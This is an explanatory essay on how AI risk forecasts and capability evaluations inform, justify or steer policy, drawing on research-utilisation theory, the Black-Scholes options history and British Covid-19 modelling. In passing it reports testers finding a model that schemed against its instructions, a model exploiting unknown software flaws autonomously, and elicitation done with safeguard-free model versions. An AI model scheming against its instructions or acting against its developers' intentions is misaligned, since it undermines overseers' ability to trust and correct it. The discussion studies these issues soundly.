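# How AI risk forecasts and capability evaluations can become instruments that justify policy

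## What does it mean for a forecast or a test to justify a policy?

Governments and AI companies increasingly defend their decisions with forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and tests of what a particular AI model can do. They often have to decide before the evidence is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An institution can use a forecast or a test to help make that choice, or to defend a choice it has already made.

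In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. During testing the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the test results, those findings led the company to offer the model only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In another case, a policy had already been proposed when the test results came out. NIST, the US standards agency, announced in September 2025 that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win more bipartisan support for an existing bill to ban DeepSeek from government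 devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

### Forecasts, tests and thresholds

A forecast is a statement of how likely something is, or when it will happen, that someone can later check. "There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI model will run a month-long software project without help" is a forecast if its author has said what counts as running the project. A scenario describes what would follow from chosen assumptions, whether or not that outcome is the most likely one. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* summarises the experts' view that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate. An analyst who assumes a plateau and works out what it would mean for employment has written a scenario. The scenario isn't wrong merely because the plateau doesn't happen, so a minister who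 quotes it as a forecast is presenting it as a prediction the analyst didn't make.

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a test into parts, which include the ability in question, the tasks that stand in for it, the exact version of the model, the tools it may use and the rule for scoring its answers. The tasks can be very different from the ability that people think they measure. For example, *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) mentions the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and points out that practising law is different from passing the exam.

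A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines an ability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on biology, its staff gave the model research tools, studied its failures, rewrote their prompts to address them, and where necessary used a version without safeguards to avoid refusals. For the automated tests, they reported the highest score that any version reached. If elicitation is weak, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers stopped too soon.

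Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are not probabilities. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34%.) But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. Someone could therefore accurately cite the first study to raise alarm or the second to reassure.

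A threshold is the result at which a rule or company policy demands some action. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI has sped up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Companies usually set their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that links evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. At least 12 companies had a framework by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the number had more than doubled within the year. Test results can also influence a decision that a framework doesn't require. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and said in a footnote that its framework had not required it to do so.

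### How institutions use expert knowledge

Researchers were studying how officials use research long before AI policy. In a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Carol Weiss, who spent years studying the US government's use of social science, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. Two fit the textbook picture, in which new knowledge tends to be applied simply because it exists, or someone with a problem looks for the missing information and acts on it. Three describe looser influence: researchers are one of many groups searching for answers together, their concepts gradually shape how officials see a problem, or research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of the day.

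The remaining two models come closest to the DeepSeek case. In what Weiss called the political model, people have already taken a stand that research is unlikely to shift, and they use findings to argue for it. In the tactical model, the content of the research hardly matters. An agency may point to a study to deflect criticism, or ally itself with well-known researchers to gain prestige. Weiss did not consider political use misconduct. She thought findings were more likely to make a difference when they supported a position people already held, and she wanted all sides to have access to them.

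She was more doubtful about the textbook picture, in which a study settles a decision directly. She argued that this requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear and powerful, arrive on time, and not conflict with strong political interests. Later scholarship mostly supports her. Gormley concluded in 2011 that officials are more likely to use research to reinforce an opinion than to form a new one. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) takes the same view but allows for exceptions. For example, a formula uses census counts to set the number of seats each US state gets in Congress, so nobody has to be persuaded. AI thresholds are, in effect, an attempt to create more such exceptions, though the census has the advantage that people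 broadly agree on what it counts.

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell (2008), a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, distinguished three functions of knowledge and asked when each is likely. Knowledge can help an organisation solve a problem (instrumental), give it authority because it is seen to consult experts (legitimising), or lend weight to a position it already holds (substantiating). Organisations that the public judges by their results have most reason to use knowledge instrumentally, while those judged by their statements and decisions have more reason to display it. Substantiating use becomes likely when people disagree about a policy but accept that scientific evidence is a proper way to settle the disagreement.

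Arguments about AI often meet both conditions, so on Boswell's account we should expect a good deal of substantiating use from every side. Her evidence is only suggestive. She chose to study the European Commission's immigration directorate because both the organisation and the subject made symbolic use likely, so we can't infer from her case how common it is elsewhere. The functions can also occur together. In *The return of the expert*, Boswell (2020) saw all three in the British government's handling of Covid-19, along with a fourth motive, which was that ministers could blame the scientific advice if things went wrong.

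### Informing, justifying, steering and changing the world

Suppose a government is considering licences for the most capable AI models, and a laboratory tests one such model for skill at breaking into computer systems. The test could relate to the licensing decision in at least four ways, which critics of AI evidence often fail to distinguish.

A test informs a government's decision if at least two results that could realistically have come out would have led to different choices. If the government would have made the same choice whatever the result, but cites the test anyway, that is justificatory use, which means citing a forecast or test to defend a decision that it did not determine.

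Steering means shaping the evidence itself, by choosing assumptions, tests, thresholds or what to publish so that a wanted conclusion becomes more likely. An official who favours licences might insist on months of elicitation, while one who opposes them might give the testers two days. Steering and justificatory use can each occur without the other. A company might steer a test whose result a regulator then uses in good faith to make a decision, and a politician might cite a sound test to justify a vote they had already decided to cast.

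Performativity is the effect, intended or not, that using a model has on the world. The standard example is option-pricing models in finance. A forecast that a rival country will soon have powerful AI may lead a government to spend more on its own AI, and the rival may respond, so that powerful AI may arrive sooner. Counterperformativity occurs when using a model makes the world less like the model. For example, a warning about AI-driven attacks may lead companies to fix their systems, causing the attacks to fail.

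None of the four requires fraud, and citing evidence for a fixed position may even do some good. *The Political Use of Evidence and Its Contribution to Democratic Discourse*, by Schlaufer, Stucki and Sager, drew on 11,128 documents from Swiss referendum campaigns on health and education, where campaigners always use evidence to support a side. One part of the project compared 63 newspaper articles that cited policy evaluations with 63 similar ones that cited no evidence. The articles with evaluations more often gave reasons for their claims, tended to include opposing views, and were less likely to attack opponents personally. The researchers did not check whether the articles reported the evidence accurately, so the finding covers only the quality of the argument. Strong evidence can also shift attitudes, as it did in an experiment with local officials across the United States that Good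 Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes.

### Signs of justificatory use, and why they mislead

Outsiders cannot observe d(r) because they see only the result that came out. The National Research Council's committee doubted that even the users of research could say exactly how they had used it. That leaves only indirect evidence, and each piece of it has an innocent explanation.

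Timing is the easiest to check. In spring 2024 OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before safety testing had begun, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal. Unnamed insiders also told the Post that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. Windows Central reported that an OpenAI spokesman acknowledged the launch had been stressful. The party by itself proves little, because companies have to plan launches in advance, and a date is still provisional if somebody has the authority and the time to cancel it. The complaint about rushing is more worrying because it bears on whether the testers could have stopped the launch. Timing is ambiguous for governments too. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* records that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked or banned DeepSeek on government devices by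 early 2025. That was months before the American test, but they may have had good security reasons of their own, and a later test can confirm an earlier judgement.

Showing that the opposite result would have changed nothing is more revealing, but much harder. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht complained that companies kept publishing worrying test results and releasing the models anyway. But an institution can also make the same decision whatever the result because it is being careful. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied strong safeguards anyway, and might well have done the same after a more reassuring score. Considering the opposite result can also mislead when two tests each give sufficient reason to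 withhold a model, because reversing either one alone would not change the decision, even though the two together determined it.

Institutions can also change assumptions or thresholds after the results are in. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that can "significantly help" capable teams create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. The company conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did so by making such teams more productive. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold in the sense it intended, and expected to revise the wording. A sceptic will say that Anthropic is changing the threshold because a model crossed it. The reply is that the threshold was badly worded, since it could not separate dangerous models from merely useful ones. Both readings fit the facts, so it helps to look at whether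 an institution's revisions loosen or tighten its obligations. Suspicion would be easier to defend if every revision loosened them, but Anthropic had also reworded a threshold for risks from models that act against their developers' intentions, and believed the new version covered several of its older models.

Changing a conclusion is different from changing the standard. Later in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by such misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. An institution that responds to evidence should make such revisions, even when they are unwelcome.

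Selective publication is the sign that follows most directly from Boswell's theory, because an organisation that wants knowledge for substantiation will publicise the findings that suit it. Carro and colleagues warn that governments may rely on selectively reported results. But some results should stay private. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, and CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough for auditors without publishing instructions for misuse or exposing trade secrets. Gaps in the record are more suspicious when the missing results are all alarming or all reassuring.

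### Who wants which answer

Developers have reasons to want both alarming and reassuring results. Striking results advertise a product, and Leicht argues that companies have skilfully used somewhat frightening findings to their advantage. The Mythos decision is open to this suspicion too, since a company that withholds a model as too capable is also telling customers how capable it is. The same companies need results that make their models look safe enough to sell. Abdu and Jacobs observe that evaluations serve as marketing, governance tools and evidence for or against regulation, while the companies being evaluated help design them.

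Safety groups can use alarming results to argue for rules, although they lose credibility if the harm never arrives. Their funders also have a stake. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for evaluations. Opponents of regulation gain from reassuring results and from past warnings about harms that never happened. Security agencies may welcome alarming findings about a foreign model, which support bans and budgets, but be less keen on findings that would stop them from using a helpful domestic model. A single result can serve several purposes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof of American dominance, while LaHood presented it as grounds for a ban.

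When testers report that a model schemed against its instructions under certain conditions, people who already feared scheming notice that it happened, while people who did not fear it notice that the testers had set up the conditions. Leicht compares this to the drawing that looks like a rabbit to some people and a duck to others.

A motive is a reason to examine a forecast or test more closely, but it is not evidence of distortion, since nearly everyone involved has a motive and some have motives that pull both ways. A forecast can also be useful to someone and still be true. A security agency that wants a larger budget may correctly predict an attack, and a company that wants to sell a model may correctly report that it is safe. Whether the DeepSeek findings are right depends on how the Center ran its comparison, not on LaHood's enthusiasm for them. Other laboratories can repeat much of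 that comparison because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models.

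## How can a model change the thing it describes?

An economist who checks a theory of prices against the market may find that the market has changed because traders read the theory and started to use it. By contrast, testing DeepSeek's models doesn't change them, so a second laboratory would be measuring the same thing as the first. The best-documented example of a theory changing a market is a formula for pricing stock options that reached the Chicago markets in 1973. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) used the formula to argue that financial economics altered the markets it analysed.

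### What the formula computes

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price (the strike price) up to a given date. A put option gives the right to sell. Suppose a share costs $100 and an investor who expects it to rise pays a few dollars for a call with a strike price of $100. If the share stands at $120 when the option expires, she can buy at $100 and sell at $120. If the share has fallen, she loses only what she paid for the option. A fair price for the option isn't obvious. MacKenzie and Bamford write in *Counterperformativity* that before 1973 the professionals who sold options, often to laypeople, typically charged far more than the later theory could justify.

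The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton worked out the option's price by calculating what it would cost to imitate it with other assets. In a much simplified version, the $100 share will be worth either $120 or $90 when the option expires, and a trader can borrow without interest. The call will then pay either $20 or nothing. The trader can get the same result by borrowing $60, adding $6.67 of her own money and buying two-thirds of a share. If the share rises, her holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after she repays the loan. If it falls, her holding is worth $60, which leaves nothing. The option should therefore cost $6.67 too. If other people are paying $9, she can sell them the option, buy the imitation and keep $2.33 whether the share rises or falls, so she doesn't need to know how likely it is to rise. Trading on a price discrepancy like this is called arbitrage,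 and competition for the profit tends to push the option's price back towards $6.67.

In the full Black-Scholes-Merton model the share price moves constantly, so the trader has to keep adjusting her mix of shares and borrowing. Black, Scholes and Merton assumed that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow at the riskless rate of interest, and that share prices follow a "lognormal random walk", in which very large sudden moves are extremely rare. The option's price then depends on the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates. Of these, only volatility is hard to observe. For a three-month call with a strike price of $100 on a share trading at $100, with an interest rate of zero, the formula gives about $3.99 if volatility is 20% a year and $5.98 if it is 30%.

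Traders can also use the formula to calculate volatility from an option's price. If that call sells for $5.98, its "implied volatility" is 30%. Since volatility is a property of the share, options on the same share with the same expiry date should all have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. Researchers could check that prediction against real prices.

### Chicago, 1973 to 1987

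The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first exchange devoted solely to options, opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices for the first day. Calls on the exchange were trading 30–40% above those prices. Gladstein phoned Scholes in a panic and told him the model was a joke. Scholes checked and assured him it was right, and Gladstein then asked his firm for more money so that he could sell the overpriced options.

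Black began selling traders printed sheets of theoretical prices, and some traders quoted prices straight from the page. His subscribers also received instructions for "spreading", which meant buying the option with the lower implied volatility and selling the one with the higher, when both were on the same share. Traders who did this would have pushed the two volatilities closer to being equal, as the model predicted they would be.

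Prices did move towards the model. Black and Scholes had tested it on a New York broker's records and found only an approximate fit, and a student of Scholes found that early Chicago prices fitted even less well. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts that by the late 1970s the discrepancies were too small to matter economically.

The most thorough early tests were by Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had traded options himself. He used the exchange's electronic records for its 30 most active classes of option from August 1976 to August 1978. Determining the price took some judgement, because the same Polaroid call option traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the shares apparently stayed at $37.50. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when he thought special circumstances distorted prices. The model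 fitted well by the standards of social science. For options on share indices, typical deviations had fallen below 1% by 1986, according to Athenarium's blog post *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*. But as MacKenzie points out, spreading removed the discrepancies that Rubinstein was looking for, so the traders may have contributed to the model's good fit.

Market conditions also came to resemble the model's assumptions. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, stopped American investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Options market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, later gained an exception. They could borrow the full price of the shares they held as a hedge, as long as they held roughly the number calculated from the model. The model assumed that traders could borrow the full price of a share, and this exception, itself based on the model, made that true, at least for the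 traders who mattered most. Trading costs also fell, though the model was at most one reason among several.

The model may also have made options respectable. Britain had banned them in 1734 and Illinois in 1874, and when the Chicago exchange's founders sought permission to open, one regulator compared options to marijuana and thalidomide. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, credited the model with changing this. "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options," he told MacKenzie. Boswell calls this the legitimising function of knowledge. But Rissman's account is one insider's memory, from a 1999 interview, and economists had lent the exchange their authority before the formula was ready. A consultancy hired prominent academics to help make the case for options trading in a 1969 report, which didn't draw on Black and Scholes's work.

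MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, concluded that option pricing theory succeeded because traders used it for arbitrage and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered price patterns that already existed.

The good fit ended with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. That day the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, the S&P 500 index fell about 20%, and futures on the S&P 500 (contracts to trade the index later at a price set now) fell 29%. Rubinstein and a colleague later calculated that the fall in the futures would have had a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ if share prices had followed the lognormal random walk. Since the crash, options with different strike prices have had different implied volatilities. On a graph, the nearly flat line that the model predicted became a slope or a curve, which traders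 call a skew or a smile. Puts that pay out only after a steep fall, for example, have cost more than the model predicts.

### Four kinds of performativity

MacKenzie classified the possible relations between economics and the economy as follows:

- Generic performativity: market participants, regulators or others use some aspect of economics, such as a theory, model, procedure or data set.
- Effective performativity: the practical use of that aspect of economics has an effect on economic processes.
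- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes: its practical use makes economic processes more like their depiction by economics.
- Counterperformativity: its practical use makes economic processes less like their depiction by economics.

Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity are both forms of effective performativity, which is the kind defined earlier. Effective performativity is itself a form of generic performativity, which can also occur without any effect. Two critics have in effect suggested that this happened in America's radio spectrum auctions, where game theory served only as a gloss on outcomes that would have been much the same without it. When officials cite a model in this way to defend their choice, they are making justificatory use of it.

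MacKenzie did not believe that adopting a model is always enough to make it true. Suppose that Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published a formula that gave double the correct price, and that nobody noticed. People who bought options at those prices would have systematically lost money, and the sellers would have made easy profits. Traders might have used the mistaken formula for a while, but not for long.

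### Portfolio insurance and the crash

The main candidate for counterperformativity in the history of options is portfolio insurance. An investor whose shares trade at $35 can limit her losses by buying a put option that lets her sell at $30, but regularly paying for puts greatly reduces her returns. In 1976 Hayne Leland, an economist at Berkeley, realised that investors could instead imitate the put, using the same reasoning that Black, Scholes and Merton had used to price it. They would sell some of their shares, or futures on a share index, whenever prices fell, and buy again when prices rose. By the mid-1980s Leland's firm and its competitors were providing this service to many large institutions.

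The reasoning assumes that an investor can trade without affecting the market price, which is reasonable for one investor but not for many large ones selling together. Their sales push the price down, and the method then requires them to sell more. On the day of the crash, Leland's futures trader told his bosses that making all the sales the method required would drive prices to zero. To the extent that such selling deepened the crash, people relying on the model helped cause an event that should almost never happen under the model.

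It is still unclear how much portfolio insurance worsened the crash, and MacKenzie judged it impossible to determine. The mechanism is plausible and many of the sales certainly took place, but the market might have fallen a long way without them.

Counterperformativity can also come from gaming. Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies let the designers of mortgage-backed securities download the software that would rate their products. As MacKenzie and Bamford describe, the designers looked for the highest-yielding collection of loans that would still get a good rating, which usually meant the riskiest. Subprime securities then defaulted at around a hundred times the rates assumed in one agency's 2006 model, although those rates had been defensible given the experience up to then. (Banks had a similar incentive to game the risk models that determined how much capital they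 needed.)

Sometimes the effect is intentional. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States, so its failure would be a disaster. Around 2000, MacKenzie found that the corporation was using a family of models in which extreme price moves are far more common than in the standard ones. It had adopted them to make markets less likely to behave that way.

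### How much of the story survives?

The simplest objection is that the formula was correct and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replied that prices moved away from the model after 1987, which would be strange if traders had learned the right formula. His reply isn't decisive, because they could have learned the formula in the 1970s and its main flaw in 1987. But he also cited evidence that the flaw in the random-walk assumption doesn't fully explain the size of the skew, and suggested that the skew partly reflects the market's collective defence against another systemic crisis.

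Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, and takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. On this view, the smile looks like traders' acknowledgement that the model was false. This is a strong argument against the claim that the whole theory came true, but it doesn't rule out that part of it did. Traders set option prices, so a formula they all use can bring those prices into line with it, but using the formula doesn't stop share prices from crashing. In the decade before 1987, option prices could therefore come to match the model while its assumption about share prices remained false.

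The model's effect is also hard to isolate because it was published in 1973, the year the exchange opened. The exchange replaced informal deals with standard contracts that professionals competed to trade, and that alone would have brought down inflated prices. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the model. The economist Scott Mixon also found that some features of option pricing did not change when exchange trading began, so the model can't have created them.

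Other critics object to the concept. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worried that the bar for calling a theory "performed" might be too low. Markets exist only because people act in certain ways, so saying that people perform markets in this weak sense is not very interesting. The term "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances such as "I apologise", where saying the words performs the act. Critics such as Maki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, object to stretching it to cover the effects of economic theories. MacKenzie and Bamford largely concede the point. Publishing the model did not make it true, and they describe their claims as ordinary claims about cause and effect.

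By that standard, the evidence is strongest for the claims that need the least inference. Traders used the model and began to talk about buying and selling volatility instead of options. The exception to Regulation T explicitly depended on the model. Spreading probably helped to flatten implied volatilities, though this is unproven. The evidence doesn't show that the model caused most of the fall in option prices, or that its use made it permanently accurate.

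### A forecast that changes its own odds

Computer scientists use the term performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020) by Perdomo and colleagues, for the general problem of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In the simplest version, a forecaster announces that an event has probability *p*, people react, and the event's true probability becomes *f(p)*. The forecast is accurate only if *p = f(p)*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*.

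Let *f(p)* be the probability of an event after a forecast of *p* is published. The forecast is accurate if *p = f(p)*. Suppose warnings that a bank will fail make failure more likely because depositors withdraw their money. If *f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p*, the accurate forecast is *p* = 0.2. Now suppose warnings of an attack on a hospital's computers make a successful attack less likely because the hospital improves its defences. If *f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p*, the accurate forecast is *p* = 0.4.

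| Announced probability | True probability of bank failure | True probability of successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If a forecaster privately and correctly estimates a 60% chance of an attack, publishing the estimate makes it wrong, because the chance then falls to 30%. If she then announces 30%, the hospital relaxes and the chance rises to 45%. Further corrections would take her to 37.5%, then 41.25%, and gradually closer to 40%. In practice she may get only one attempt, and to get it right she would have to know how people will react. Because the forecast changes the outcome, it is also hard to score a warning that people heeded.

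An accurate forecast can still do harm. The forecast of 20% for the bank is exactly right, but it makes the bank twice as likely to fail as a forecast of zero would have. A forecaster who cared only about preventing harm would instead announce that the attack was certain and the bank perfectly safe, and the true risk in each case would be 10%. The wish to prevent harm can therefore tempt forecasters to exaggerate one risk and play down another. This works only if people believe them, and after a few such announcements *f* would probably change.

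There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money, which they do only when a forecast puts the risk above 50%. Then a forecast of either 5% or 90% would be accurate if published. A forecaster with a reputation for accuracy could in effect choose whether the bank survives, and her record would not suffer either way.

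### When could this happen with AI?

An AI forecast or test can have such effects only if people act on it, rather than just quote it in a speech, and their actions can change the outcome. A published score doesn't alter what the tested model can do, just as the options formula couldn't stop share prices from crashing, but it can alter the next model if the developer trains that model to do better on the same test. Forecasts of when some ability will arrive are more likely to affect the outcome, since they can influence how much companies invest and how strictly governments regulate.

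A model or test is likely to have stronger effects when an institution builds it into its procedures. MacKenzie notes that a model built into routines and devices can have effects even when the people using them doubt the model or don't know it exists. A threshold in a safety framework could work this way. Once a company ties costly safeguards to a test score, its staff have a reason to care about the score even if they doubt the test.

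The biggest difference from options pricing is that AI forecasting has little equivalent of arbitrage. People who traded on a bad options formula would soon have lost money to people who knew better. A government that relies on a bad forecast for 2035 may not find out for years, and its critics usually can't profit by correcting it. A mistaken AI forecast could keep its influence for longer than a mistaken options formula, whether it led to too many restrictions or too few.

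Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, meet these conditions better than most AI evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how benchmarks affect the industry, and cites MacKenzie in describing funders' decisions as performative. Funders give money to companies with high scores, which makes high scores more valuable. The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, the media, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. Language models make the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders in one version, and simple rules make them in another.

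The researchers simulated what happens when an evaluator keeps its benchmarks secret, a common defence against companies that train for the test. Each simulated company had a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each of 13 benchmarks rewarded a different mix of these abilities. The private version of a benchmark rewarded a somewhat different mix from the public one. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a company's score and how well its model served the consumers whose needs best matched that benchmark.

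In all ten runs with language models making the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. One of those three was a clinical reasoning test that mainly rewarded knowledge. The private version of the test gave more credit for general reasoning, where the companies were stronger because the other benchmarks had rewarded it. Scores went up, but the models were no more useful to clinicians. When rules made the decisions instead, the gap changed in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

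This pattern depended on the companies' earlier investments, which the benchmarks had shaped. When the researchers applied the same scoring change to the companies' starting abilities, the result was in the wrong direction on three benchmarks. The companies' reaction to the secrecy seems to have mattered much less. In the rule-based runs, 93–96% of the change in the gap came directly from the new scoring.

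None of this is evidence that real companies behave the same way. The researchers wrote the rule that makes abilities grow towards whatever the benchmarks reward, chose the mixtures, and defined what satisfies consumers. Some results are sensitive to those choices. When they included a test of specialist expertise among the opening benchmarks, the gap for clinical reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When they counted only consumers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. Dave and colleagues therefore present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

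They also left out companies' internal tests, including those that safety frameworks tie to release decisions. To learn whether a dangerous-capability threshold changes what companies build, researchers would need records of what the companies trained their models to do before and after adopting it.

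## What did pandemic models do for governments?

Britain's response to Covid-19 left an unusually full record of how a government used models. Government advisers published many of their papers, MPs questioned them within days of a major decision, and a public inquiry later took evidence from the people involved. University groups did most of the modelling and compared their results in a committee called SPI-M-O, which reported to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. SAGE's advice reached ministers mainly through Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England.

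### Report 9 and the first lockdown

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which presented the best-known model of the pandemic. The team simulated the population of Great Britain person by person, placed people in households, schools and workplaces, and let the virus spread through their contacts. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They modelled each policy as a change in the number of contacts. For distancing of the whole population, for example, they assumed 25% fewer contacts at work, 75% fewer in the wider community and 25% more at home.

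| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times the supply |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing for over-70s, for three to four months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times surge capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities | 8,700–39,000 over two years | 1,200–4,900 beds, with about 5,000 available |

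The range for suppression depends on how many intensive-care cases trigger distancing and closures. Distancing would be in force for 71–78% of the two years.

Ferguson and colleagues called the scenario with no measures unlikely, since people would change their behaviour anyway. They did not consider ethics or economics, but still concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". The simulation alone can't support that conclusion, which also requires judging that overwhelmed hospitals would be worse than restrictions lasting most of two years. Many people would agree with that judgement, but it was for ministers to make.

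The Guardian (2020) said the report was credited with convincing the government to change course, but the sequence of events suggests it played a smaller role. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists* reports that the modelling committee had already warned on 2 March of more than 500,000 deaths. Ferguson told the Guardian that one of the report's alarming estimates, the one for mitigation, wasn't new. Heather Hallett, who chaired the public inquiry, said in her statement *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four UK governments had known the virus might infect up to 80% of the population in the worst case.

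In their mid-March report, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had concluded only "in the last few days" that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. Experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimated demand for intensive care, and the NHS had become more certain of the limits of its hospital capacity. According to an account in the Saudi Gazette, Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, was already in meetings about a new strategy over the weekend of 14–15 March, with a graph on a whiteboard showing more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors. On Monday 16 March, the day the report came out, the government asked people to avoid non-essential contact. It ordered a lockdown a week later.

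Publishing the report therefore can't have started the change. But the team had been sharing its results with officials for weeks, and those estimates and the news from Italy probably informed the decision. The published report then probably helped to justify it.

The modellers had also been slow to examine the policy the government eventually chose. Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), a table dated 2 March, covers school closures, isolation, quarantine and distancing for older people, but not distancing for everyone. John Edmunds, a leading modeller, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O spent too little time on lockdowns in early March because he wasn't sure they were politically acceptable. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's report on political decisions, blames the government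 for not telling its advisers its aims and "red lines". The modellers guessed what ministers would accept, which favoured weaker measures without anyone having to ask for that result.

### The charts of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown in England. Before he spoke, Vallance and Whitty presented charts. One showed several modelling groups' curves for daily deaths in England over the winter if neither policy nor behaviour changed. The highest curve reached about 4,000 deaths a day. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) date the curves to early October and label them, in capitals, as scenarios and "not predictions or forecasts".

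In the Science Media Centre's *Expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, Ferguson explained that the curves were preliminary work towards a new "reasonable worst case", which the NHS and others use for planning. The modellers intended the curves to be pessimistic, and assumed that each infected person would infect 1.3 to 1.5 others and that the regional restrictions introduced in October would have minimal impact.

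The curves were three weeks old, so critics could already check them against actual deaths. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read the values for 1 November off the chart. The actual average was just over 200 deaths a day. The highest curve, from Public Health England and Cambridge, showed 1,000, and Imperial's showed about 486, but the other two were close, at 266 and 234. The critics were therefore right about the highest curve, which made the headlines, but not if they meant all four.

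The government also had to correct two other charts, which projected hospital admissions and deaths six weeks ahead. The correction lowered the top of the projected range for deaths in early December from 1,500 a day to just under 1,000, according to City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*. A note on the corrected slides says the error did not affect the conclusions.

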